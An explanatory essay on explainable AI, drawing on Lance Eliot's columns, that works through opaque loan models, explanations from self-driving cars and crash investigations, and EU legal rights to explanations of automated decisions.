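# Lance Eliot on explainable AI and demands for transparency

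## Who Lance Eliot is and why he thinks opaque AI is a problem

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes about AI ethics, self-driving cars and the use of AI in law. Since at least 2021 he has written and spoken about explainable AI (XAI), which refers to methods meant to explain, in terms people can use, why an AI system produced a given output. These methods are needed because of "black box" systems, where people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Eliot treats this opacity as an ethical and legal problem as much as an engineering one.

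He advises law firms through his company, Techbrium Inc. His National Law Review biography also describes him as a former technology executive, venture capitalist, consulting partner and University of Southern California professor who headed an AI lab there. He held a fellowship at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, according to New Law Journal. His widest audience is probably at Forbes, where his column had drawn more than 8.1 million views, according to the biography.

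The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published about seventy of Eliot's columns between July 2020 and December 2022, mostly weekly. In 2020 he also released several research preprints, including *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* in August and *AI and Legal Argumentation* in September, which both use a scale for how much legal reasoning a program does by itself. That November he presented the scale on an Oxford law blog in *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law*. He complained there that vendors and labs tout their LegalTech (software that does or supports legal work) and that the public has trouble telling what is worthwhile from what isn't.

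One of Eliot's early pieces on explainability, *Explaining AI explainability amid a legally explainable vantage point*, ran in the Daily Journal on April 9, 2021. He wrote of "a serious uproar" over the importance of explanations, with lawyers in the middle of it, partly because their own LegalTech may be no more explainable. Three days later he released an eight-minute episode on explainable AI on his podcast *AI & Law*, followed on May 8 by one on his other podcast, *Self-Driving Cars*. He returned to the topic on *AI & Law* in June 2022 and again on August 7, 2022, under the title "Explainable AI and Legal Meaningfulness". *Self-Driving Cars* was still releasing episodes in June 2026, according to the listing site Play Podcasts.

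### A loan model with the lid off

*Thinking about Explainable AI (XAI) and Litigation Defensibility* (2019), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how lending changed over about thirty years. An entrepreneur once applied in person to a loan officer at a bank. Later she applied online, but an officer still had the final say. Now an algorithm often makes the decision. That algorithm is built with machine learning, which fits a mathematical model to data instead of relying on rules written by hand. The lender collects records of old loans and who repaid them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those records well.

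A hypothetical lender looks at only three facts: income in tens of thousands of dollars, recent missed payments, and years in the current job. An applicant earns $40,000, has missed two payments and has held her job for three years, so her numbers are 4, 2 and 3.

The lender could use a points table that gives two points for each ten thousand of income, subtracts three for each missed payment, and adds one for each year in the job. The lender approves anyone with six points or more. The applicant gets 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the lender refuses her. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly how it reaches a decision. She can see that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 8 and been approved. She can also contest the decision, for instance by showing that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake.

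Or the lender could use a neural network, which passes the same three facts through intermediate units. Each unit multiplies the facts by weights that training has set and adds up the results; if the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. A very small one might look like this:

- Unit A = 0.8 × income − 1.1 × missed payments + 0.3 × years in job
- Unit B = −0.5 × income + 0.9 × missed payments + 0.6 × years in job
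- Score = 1.2 × A − 1.7 × B, and the lender approves if the score is above zero

For this applicant A comes to 1.9 and B to 1.6, so the score is −0.44 and the lender refuses her again.

Every step is there, and anyone with a pencil can repeat it. But if she asks why she didn't get the loan, the list of sums doesn't tell her. Unit B goes up with missed payments and years in the job, and down with income, a combination lenders have no word for. An applicant with the same income and the same missed payments but only *two* years in her job scores 0.22 and gets the loan. Staying longer in a job counts against an applicant earning $40,000, but in favor of one earning $100,000 with the same payment record, for whom unit B drops to zero. You can't see this from any single weight; you have to work out how the weights interact. That takes a few minutes with two units but is hopeless by hand in models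 that sometimes have billions of parameters, a figure from the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*.

Eliot's thinking about opacity centers on the distinction between tracing an AI system's computations and making sense of them. He put it most plainly in *New AI Tool Could Aid In Unlocking The Mysteries*, an article about the use of generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, for legal work. He wrote that it is "indubitably feasible" to trace the computations, but that the difficulty lies in "trying to make logical sense of the complex internal mechanisms". The article mentions GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later.

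He is right about this, but "black box" can refer to two different problems. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself* applies the term to systems whose code is proprietary and to systems whose computations are so complex that even the scientists who made them can't follow them. Disclosure solves the first problem but not the second. If a lender publishes the two-unit network with all its weights, it has been transparent, but the applicant understands little more than before. People who demand transparency therefore have to specify which problem they want solved, or a company can satisfy the demand by releasing a very large file of numbers.

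Eliot's article conflates this puzzle with another, which is why generative AI works so well. Beisbart (2026) separates the two in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that computer scientists struggle to explain both why a system produces a certain output for a given input and why some models do exceptionally well on new data. The applicant needs an answer only to the first question. She would learn nothing about unit B from a complete theory of why neural networks generalize.

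XAI researchers have two broad ways to help her. They can build a model that people can read, like the points table, or they can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for its output afterwards. One simple method changes one input at a time and records how the score changes. Removing one missed payment raises the applicant's score to 2.41, so the lender writes to her that she was rejected because of missed payments. That is true, but it leaves out the role of job tenure, which a regulator would most want to know about. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system computed, and a letter that is entirely true can still be unfaithful if it omits an important part of that computation.

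### Why the opacity matters

A model can make good predictions for the wrong reasons for a long time. IEEE Transmitter (2024) describes a machine learning algorithm trained to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could go home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well in the records because doctors knew that asthma and pneumonia are a dangerous combination and gave them intensive care. A hospital acting on the prediction would have sent home some of the people who most needed to stay. Preventing such errors is one of four reasons for XAI that IEEE Transmitter takes from a review article. The others are showing why an output is accurate, finding ways to improve the model, and learning something new about the field.

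Eliot raises similar worries in the 25 Forbes columns he published between March 24 and June 15, 2022, all of which have self-driving cars in the title. His profile on the expert directory Thinkers360 describes each in a line or two. Many of the columns raise a controversy without settling it, but he takes a position on some points.

Eliot addressed bias most directly in an April 8 column on proxy discrimination, which he called insidious. A proxy is an innocent-looking fact that stands in for one the lender may not use. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still infer a good deal about it from her ZIP code, and a weight on ZIP code looks harmless in a list of weights. On May 22 he discussed the idea that AI biases reflect "hidden societal power dynamics", but he presented it as an emerging theory and did not endorse it. Like the job-tenure quirk, this sort of bias is hard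 to find because it lies in how the numbers combine, and someone needs both a motive and a way to look for it.

Eliot wrote on May 12 that AI auditing is "still a nascent capability" and often overlooks whether a system complies with AI ethics. On June 9 he criticized what he called AI ethics-washing, in which companies advertise ethical AI while flouting it, and said someone should call them out. The summaries on his profile don't mention explanation in either case, but both complaints depend on it. An auditor who can't see how a model works can do little more than test its outputs. It's also hard to contradict a company that calls its model fair when the company itself doesn't know what the model responds to.

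Eliot's column of May 2, 2022 was about people who already trust AI too much, out of "a nonsense belief that AI is infallible". Smith (2026), in *Explainable AI*, makes the more usual argument that "the algorithm said so" is a weak basis for an organization's trust and that explanations supply a better one. Too little trust and too much trust call for different explanations. A clear and friendly account of the output may be all that people who distrust AI need, but it could make excessive trust worse. People who trust AI too much need an explanation that shows them when to doubt it, whether they are borrowers or passengers. Smith also sees this danger, and warns that a polished explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

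Explainability also appears in the official ethics documents that Eliot recommends. UNESCO's AI ethics guidelines, which its member states adopted in November 2021, include transparency and explainability among their principles. On April 14 Eliot called them "mightily important for AI adopters everywhere". A few days earlier he had welcomed the risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, was drafting. NIST has also set out four principles for explainable AI, which Smith lists: a system should provide explanations, make them meaningful to their audience, make sure they accurately reflect how it works, and recognize its knowledge limits.

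Applying those principles to the two-unit network shows Eliot's distinction again. The full list of sums is as accurate as an account can be, but it means nothing to the applicant. The letter about missed payments means a lot to her, though it is incomplete. An explanation has to be both accurate and meaningful to the person receiving it, and it is easy to achieve only one of these.

Eliot was more cautious about what should be done. In the title of his May 25 column, he used the word "quagmire" for the question of whether people should have a legal right to know what an AI has inferred about them. On May 19 he also warned against "machine learning myopia", meaning the neglect of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit symbols and rules. Such hybrids appeal to people who want explanations because a person can read the rules, though the learned part may be as opaque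 as ever.

### People are black boxes too

A loan officer who turns someone down will give reasons if you ask her, but they may not be what led to her decision. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told Wired in 2018 that people can't explain how they do most of the things they do, and that if you insist on an explanation, you force them to make up a story. He argued that neural networks are in a similar position, so regulators should judge them by how they perform.

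The premise is common among people who study these systems. Scientific American quotes the line "The human mind is a black box" in an article on how researchers question chatbots about their own workings. Hackaday's *Peering into the Black Box of Large Language Models* (2024) borrows an example from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Sophie, a translator who grew up speaking French and English, can easily translate any English text but would struggle to write down how she does it.

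All of that seems true. If we demanded a complete and intelligible account of a machine's mechanism, we would be asking for something no human being has ever given of their own. But we can also ask for a justification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Finale Doshi-Velez, of Harvard, and Boris Babic, of the University of Toronto, explored the difference between explanation and justification at a conference in 2022. An explanation in the narrow sense identifies the factors that produced a decision, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision a good one.

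That distinction largely answers Hinton. A bank asks a loan officer for her reasons, not for an account of her neurons. Her reasons are useful even if she thought of them afterwards, because a supervisor can check them against the file and against how she treated the last applicant. If she says that three years is too long to stay in one job, someone will tell her that this is nonsense. The small network in effect applied the same rule, but nobody objected because nobody knew it was doing so.

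A model's quirk also affects everyone who applies, not just the people who see a particular officer. But a model can be tested by running the same application thousands of times with small changes, such as one year less in the job or a different ZIP code, to see when the answer changes. This wouldn't work with an officer, because she would remember the first file. So it isn't obviously unfair to expect more of the model, since more is possible and takes little effort.

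Hinton's argument is still partly right. A lending model that comes with excellent reasons but leads to bad loans is a bad model, and you find that out by measuring its performance. But the result depends on what you test it against. The rule that asthma patients were at low risk would have passed a test against the hospital's own records.

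## What self-driving cars should be able to explain

A passenger in a self-driving car may want an explanation within seconds, while the car is still moving. Eliot argues for giving passengers explanations in *The Rocky Road Toward Explainable AI (XAI) For AI Autonomous Cars*, a column for the news site AI Trends. According to its subtitle, the AI systems that pilot these cars "will need to provide explanations to curious passengers" about the route. Eponymous Pickle's May 2021 blog post, *Explaining AI in Context*, reproduces the column's opening.

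The column begins with a doctor who tells a patient with a sore shoulder to rest the arm and writes a prescription. The patient asks why. The doctor might recite shoulder anatomy and the chemistry of the drug, which is probably not what the patient wanted. Gruff doctors used to say little more than that the shoulder needed help. Medical schools now grade students on how they deal with patients, but Eliot doubts that this completely solves the problem. He calls explaining "both art and science" because it involves an explainer and a recipient, and he compares asking for an explanation to opening Pandora's box.

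A self-driving car could explain a stop too technically or too vaguely. A screen could show that the planner's collision cost had crossed its threshold, but hardly any passenger would understand that. A recorded voice could say that the car was stopping for everyone's safety, but passengers would learn nothing from it because the same message would fit any stop.

The analogy is weak in one respect. A doctor normally has a diagnosis before she starts talking and only has to explain it well, but when a neural network drives the car, somebody first has to find out why the car acted as it did.

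The choice of route, which Eliot's subtitle mentions, is easy to explain. Navigation software typically adds up expected travel times along the possible routes and picks the smallest total. If the usual way takes 18 minutes because of roadworks and a detour takes 14, the car can display both numbers. That explanation is faithful, and anyone can understand it. Sudden braking is harder to explain, and passengers are most likely to ask about it.

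### A car that brakes for no visible reason

The example in Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain* starts with an indignant question to the car about why it turned instead of stopping. A stop can be just as puzzling. Suppose a driverless taxi is doing 30 mph on an apparently empty street when it brakes hard to a stop, and a van runs into the back of it.

The passenger mainly wants to know whether she is in danger and whether she should stay in her seat. If there is a vehicle ahead, "Stopping for a vehicle ahead" would be enough. Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the car stops in about 2.7 seconds, which is only long enough for a voice to speak six or seven words. The explanation will have to come during the stop or after it.

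That may be too late to do much for her trust. In 2019 Na Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan put 32 people in a driving simulator and compared four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, one afterwards, and one with a chance to approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but anxiety and mental workload stayed the same. A car can announce a lane change or a detour in advance, but it has no time to do so for an obstacle its sensors picked up a tenth of a second ago.

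The next morning, an engineer has all day to examine the same stop. She replays the sensor recordings through the same version of the software, removing objects and shadows from the scene one at a time. If the car no longer brakes when she removes a shadow, she can suspect that the shadow caused the stop. She also needs to know whether the system detected a vehicle that wasn't there or correctly detected something harmless and stopped anyway, because the two errors need different repairs. Companies have built tools for this kind of work for years. In 2019, Uber and GM released tools for visualizing the inputs of self-driving software, according to the magazine Internal Auditor.

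An investigator has to establish why the taxi stopped, and the van driver's insurer will want to know whether the stop was justified. Both would treat an explanation from the company as evidence, but the company has a stake in the result. They therefore need the original sensor data and brake commands, with times, from before, during and after the crash. They also need to know which software was running and whether anyone had modified the car. (Eliot devoted a podcast episode in May 2021 to why self-driving cars allow "no gearhead tinkering".) With those records, an outside expert can repeat the engineer's tests. A fluent explanation that the company's software writes a month later is much weaker evidence, even if it is right. A record of what the passenger's screen showed at the time is also worth keeping, since it may have affected what she did.

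The summary of Eliot's April 28, 2022 column on Thinkers360 warns that "AI accidents of all kinds are coming" and urges people to anticipate them. A month later, Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) argued that courts and insurers need explainable AI. It opens with a crash in Australia that March, in which a Tesla Model 3 on "autopilot" hit a pedestrian and caused life-threatening injuries. The article describes the decisions of such cars as often opaque even to their manufacturers. However, Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so an investigator of that crash would also need to know what the driver was doing, which an explanation of the software would not cover.

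### The traffic cone and the cyclist

In 2026, engineers at the self-driving car company Motional and researchers at MIT published the best evidence from real roads that explanations help. Their method, published in *Nature*, is called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes how the team tried it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat.

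A neural planner normally turns information about the road into a driving plan without any intermediate step that people can name. CW-Net adds a step that translates the network's internal numbers into concepts like "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist". These concepts appear on a dashboard, and the final decision depends only on them.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Say that each concept gets a score between 0 and 1, and that the car brakes if this sum is above zero:

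Braking = 4 × stopped vehicle + 3 × cyclist − 2

With a stopped-vehicle score of 0.9 and a cyclist score of 0.1, the sum is 1.9 and the car brakes. If the stopped-vehicle score is changed to zero, the sum becomes −1.7 and the car drives on. The concept on the dashboard therefore causes the braking, in the sense that changing its score changes what the car does. Tomov calls such explanations "causally faithful". An explanation that a separate program writes afterwards is not guaranteed to be causally faithful.

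In one trial, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator reasonably assumed that the cone was the problem, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, though no such vehicle existed. Tomov attributes this to the planner's past training data and says the explanation made the fault easier to understand, predict and eventually fix.

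An ordinary experiment, which anyone could have done without CW-Net, ruled out the cone as the cause. But anything else on the street could still have been responsible, and the display narrowed the search to one false detection. This is roughly what the engineer in the taxi example needs.

In another trial, the car detected a cyclist and stopped properly, so nothing looked wrong from the outside. The display showed that the experimental planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the safety driver became more careful. Later analysis found that a safety backup system had applied the brakes.

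In that case the display was useful because it showed that a concept that should have mattered had no effect. But the case also seems to conflict with Tomov's more general claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The braking came from outside the planner, and it took follow-up work to establish that. CW-Net can be perfectly faithful to the planner and still leave out the part of the car that braked, so an investigator would need a record of both the planner and that part.

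These trials partly support Eliot, as they make a good case that explanations help engineers and safety drivers. Zewe (2026) likewise reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. The loss in driving performance seems small, as Tomov gives a difference of less than 1% against top algorithms. But the planner was an early experimental version with "notable gaps", so there were many faults for the display to reveal, and the account comes from the company that built it. The safety driver could also act on what he learned by watching the cyclist more closely, whereas Eliot's curious passenger sits in the back without a brake pedal.

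### When the explanation is wrong

In the phantom vehicle example, the screen reports a stopped vehicle ahead, but she sees an empty road through the windshield. The message matches what the planner computed, even though no vehicle is there. She has no way to tell whether the fault is in the driving system or only in the screen.

Kaufman and three colleagues (2025) tested how 232 people reacted to faulty explanations from a self-driving car in a simulated driving study. They varied how accurate the explanations were and how difficult and potentially harmful the driving situations seemed. Participants rated their comfort relying on the car, their desire to take control, their confidence in the car's ability and their satisfaction with the explanation. Errors made all four ratings worse, especially when the errors were more serious or the situation could cause more harm. People who already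 trusted self-driving cars or knew more about them gave higher ratings.

The most interesting result is that errors in the explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability even though the driving was identical. Whether the lower ratings were justified depends on where the explanations come from. In a car with CW-Net, a wrong concept on the display is also a wrong input to the braking decision, so the passenger is right to worry. If a separate program writes the messages, the driving may be fine and the passenger has lost confidence in it for no good reason. Passengers can't be expected to know which kind of car they are in. The ratings also came from simulated rides, and people may react differently when a real car brakes hard.

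A company that wants comfortable passengers might conclude that bad explanations are worse than none or, more worryingly, that explanations only have to *sound* right. In January 2020, MIT Technology Review described how the researcher Upol Ehsan rode in a self-driving Uber with a "pacifier" screen meant to calm passengers. Ehsan and his colleague Mark Riedl were building a system that gives reasons in ordinary language. They started with a neural network that had learned to play Frogger, a 1980s video game about getting a frog across a busy road, and used examples from human players to train it to produce a reason for each move.

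Explanations learned from human players are easy to follow, but they aren't necessarily the reasons for the network's moves. A player might say that he waited for a truck to pass, and the system could learn to produce the same sentence whenever the frog waits near a truck, whatever made the network wait. This hardly matters in a game. But if a self-driving taxi stopped for no good reason, the passenger would hear a plausible one and relax when she ought to complain.

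In his May 2022 column on the myth of infallible AI, Eliot also worries about the belief that self-driving cars will be "unfailing and error-free". A car with a smooth reason for everything would encourage that belief. *Cars that Explain* requires every explanation to be faithful, whoever receives it. That seems right, but a faithful system will sometimes have to tell a passenger that the car stopped for something that probably wasn't there. This will make her less comfortable, so a company that measures success by comfort has a reason to leave it out.

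### Crash records as an alternative

Hinton's view that regulators should judge neural networks by how they perform is strongest for cars, because crashes can be counted and compared with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published the best evidence of this kind in 2025. They compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the differences are large, and measuring them doesn't require anyone to explain why a particular car braked.

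For judging whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, this is much better evidence than any explanation. A car that hits more pedestrians than human drivers do should be off the road, however well it explains itself.

Rare events are more of a problem. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving *n* million miles without a death is about e^(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is 275. So a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At two million miles a week, that takes more than two and a half years, and the company will have changed the software many times by then. Injuries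 are far more common, so Waymo could show a difference with fewer miles.

The incident with the cyclist in Las Vegas is a better argument against relying on records. The engineers believed they had two layers of protection in that situation, but they had only one. A log of outcomes would have counted the stop as a success, and a defender of testing can say it was one, since the backup system is part of the car and did its job. The engineers could have discovered the missing layer by switching off the backup on a test track, if they had thought to test for it, but the display gave them a reason to look.

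Crash investigators can learn a lot from good records without any special XAI method. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At more than 40 mph, the car was then at least a hundred meters away and had plenty of room to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't properly predict her path. It also wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

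That excellent explanation came from logs, and it was possible because the software had separate stages for classifying objects and predicting their paths, each of which left a record in terms people understand. If a single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands, the log may contain only the images, the commands and many unlabeled numbers. Investigators could still rerun the network with the pedestrian in a different place, but they couldn't look up whether it had classified her as a bicycle unless the designers had built in something like CW-Net's concepts. The choice between crash records and explanations is therefore partly a false one, because how much investigators can explain from a record depends on what the designers made the system record.

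The Uber case took more than 20 months to explain, according to Internal Auditor, and the police and the NTSB differed over the AI's role. The safety operator had been looking at a phone shortly before the crash. Both the software's mistakes and the operator's inattention were on record, but the logs could not show how much each was to blame.

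## What the law asks of an AI explanation

European law now expects companies that let software make decisions about people to justify those decisions, much as a court has to justify its own. This goes further than a crash investigation, which only has to establish what happened and why.

The summary of Eliot's April 2021 Daily Journal article mentions the general argument over AI that makes decisions automatically and "might not readily be able to explain" them. It also raises a concern about lawyers' own LegalTech, which "might or might not be sufficiently programmed for explainability". When a lender's software rejects an applicant, the applicant lacks an explanation, but when a law firm's software recommends dropping a case, the lawyer lacks one and still has to advise the client.

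The second concern doesn't apply equally to all LegalTech. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post from the law firm Debevoise, separates how useful an AI output is to its user from how easily someone can understand the process behind it. The firm made the post's cover art with ChatGPT, and a colleague went through several drafts before one conveyed the right message. She could judge the picture without knowing how the model drew it. A lawyer can likewise check a brief drafted by a program by looking up every case it cites and examining the argument, but she can't check a program's estimate of a 17% chance of winning by reading it.

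In August 2022, Eliot devoted a six-minute podcast episode to what he called "legal meaningfulness". The published description doesn't define the term. It might mean that a lawyer or court must be able to use the explanation, but that is a guess. His research papers from 2020 are more specific.

### Software that predicts a claim will fail

According to Eliot's *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), people have been trying to predict court decisions statistically since at least 1957. In one study he reviews, a model trained on nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly. A model in another study averaged 79% accuracy on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Eliot observes that much of this literature treats explaining a prediction as perhaps as important as making it.

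Suppose a homeowner wants to sue a builder over a cracked wall, six and a half years after he finished the work. Her lawyer enters the case into a program that adds up four numbers:

- Delay: −0.2 for each year since the work, so −1.3
- Claim under $20,000: −0.6
- The judge assigned to the case: −0.3
- Photographs of the damage: +0.6

The program converts the score of −1.6 into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives the homeowner a 17% chance of winning.

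The lawyer can use this to advise the homeowner. If the claim is for $15,000, it is worth about $2,500 on average before costs, so the homeowner should probably accept an offer of $4,000. The list of inputs is also completely faithful to the program, which only adds them up. But no judge could write that the homeowner loses because her claim is small, or because of who is hearing it. Eliot quotes the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato's parody of this kind of reasoning, in which an attorney finds that a judge rules for the plaintiff 84% of the time after breakfast at McDonald's. The attorney tells the judge that because the judge ate there that morning, he must decide for the plaintiff.

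For reasons a judge could use, Eliot's paper on legal argumentation turns to a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Applied to the wall, and assuming a six-year limit on such claims, it looks like this:

- Datum (the fact): the homeowner is suing six and a half years after the builder finished.
- Warrant (the rule that links the fact to the conclusion): she had to sue within six years.
- Backing (the authority for the rule): the statute that sets the time limit.
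- Claim (the conclusion): the court should dismiss the case.
- Rebuttal (the exception): if the builder deliberately hid the crack, the six years start only when she could have discovered it.

Eliot adds that an opponent can attack each of these elements, which tells the lawyer what to investigate. If the builder plastered over the crack, the claim may still be viable, but the program has no input for that fact, so its prediction would stay at 17%.

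Delay counts against the homeowner both in the program's prediction and in law, but in very different ways. If she had sued after five years and eleven months, the program would have put her chances at 18% instead of 17%, while in law the builder would have lost his entire time-limit defense.

Prediction software can work with legal issues more directly. Eliot describes Issue-Based Prediction, a program by Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus that tests hypotheses about how a court will decide the issues in a new case. If a past case contradicts a hypothesis, the program tries to explain that case and also shows it to the user, so a lawyer can challenge the explanation.

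One might object that law is only prediction. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, the homeowner learns most of what she needs to know from the 17%. Eliot takes Holmes seriously but thinks predictors would be wrong to ignore either the law or the judges. Holmes's view also isn't much use to the judge in the homeowner's case, because a judge can't reach a decision by predicting it.

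### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision, partly because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

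The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

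The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so wouldn't be enough, because the judges held that a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation. This resembles Eliot's distinction between tracing a computation and making sense of it.

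The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, the lender's letter about missed payments was roughly this kind of explanation, but it left out job tenure. A lender that reported the effect of changing each input would have had to include it. The ruling doesn't clearly require lenders to report the effect of every input, though it would be better if it did.

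Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the CJEU limited a similar workaround by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that used the AI, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

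The starting date of this right is confusing. The AI Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that classify those uses as high-risk to December 2, 2027. So the right is formally in force today, but a company asked for an explanation can reply that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk.

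The company may have an even better reply under the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act binds its operator only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a credit-scoring model already in use for as long as its owner makes no such change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. It would be odd if a right to an explanation depended on whether a lender had updated its software, and courts may well read the text differently.

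Whether Annex III covers legal software depends partly on who uses it. It includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not a law firm's tool for deciding whether to take a case. The homeowner might eventually have a right to an explanation under Article 86 if a judge relied on the program that gave her 17%, but if her own lawyer relied on it, she would have to ask the lawyer for one.

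### Are good reasons enough?

None of these rules requires a company to use an interpretable model. Some legal scholars think that is right, because the law doesn't require people to reveal their inner workings either. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, published in Internet Policy Review, defends the "Universal Inscrutability Argument". It argues that legal explainability requires reasons that justify a decision, regardless of what motivated the decision-maker: "What matters is the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that." On this view, if an AI system can produce such reasons as well as people do, it doesn't matter that they aren't anyone's motives.

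Appeal courts mostly review the written judgment and don't investigate what else may have influenced the judge. Law360's *Duty to give AI reasons* cites a similar principle from the Supreme Court of Canada, which affirmed in *Vavilov* (2019) that a decision's legitimacy depends on its reasoning as well as its outcome.

But "only that" is too strong, because the law sometimes also considers what caused a decision. If the builder had bribed the judge, the homeowner would be entitled to a new hearing however good the written reasons were. Causes also matter in discrimination law. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax authorities, who used a black box to build risk profiles for childcare benefits fraud. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator. An official could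 have given an acceptable reason for checking almost any family's file, such as a missing document, and that reason would have hidden why the software had picked the family.

Others therefore want systems whose reasoning people can inspect, at least where the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for interpretable models in criminal justice and other fields. According to *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), a manufacturer that uses a deep neural network can't explain the legal reasoning behind its decisions without extensive post-hoc analysis, "which may be inconclusive". The paper proposes combining language models with expert systems, which apply explicit rules, and Bayesian networks, which spell out the links between uncertain facts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* recommends software that represents arguments and counterarguments, much as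 Toulmin's scheme does.

US courts haven't always demanded this, even in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence although the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its formula secret. The court accepted that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. This applies the argument from justifying reasons, but it isn't very reassuring, because neither the defendant nor the appeal court could tell how much the score had influenced the judge.

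Interpretable models aren't a complete answer either. The program that rated the homeowner's claim was as interpretable as a model can be, and it still gave no legal reason. Investigators can sometimes find discrimination without reading the model, by testing a black box with applications in which only the nationality changes, but they need access to the system and the legal power to demand it. An interpretable model makes discrimination easier to find and makes it harder for an agency to claim afterwards that it didn't know.

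The same kind of test can show whether the reasons an AI system gives account for its predictions. Eliot quotes the AI and law researcher Trevor Bench-Capon, who writes that courts must give reasons partly to guide future decisions and keep them consistent. A judge who dismisses one claim for being six months late has to explain why if she allows another that is just as late. Software that writes its reasons after making a prediction doesn't have to be consistent in this way, but a court can test whether it is. If a program reports that a homeowner will lose because she missed the six-year limit, the court can enter the same claim with a date inside the limit. If her predicted chance of winning rises only from 17% to 18%, the time limit wasn't the reason for the prediction.

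An opposing op-ed listed on Internet Policy Review's *Legal system* page dismisses most talk of explainability in legal AI as "smoke and mirrors" and argues for legally sound reasoning instead of plausible stories. One way to distinguish sound reasoning from a plausible story is to test the stated reasons against other cases, which also works on a black box.

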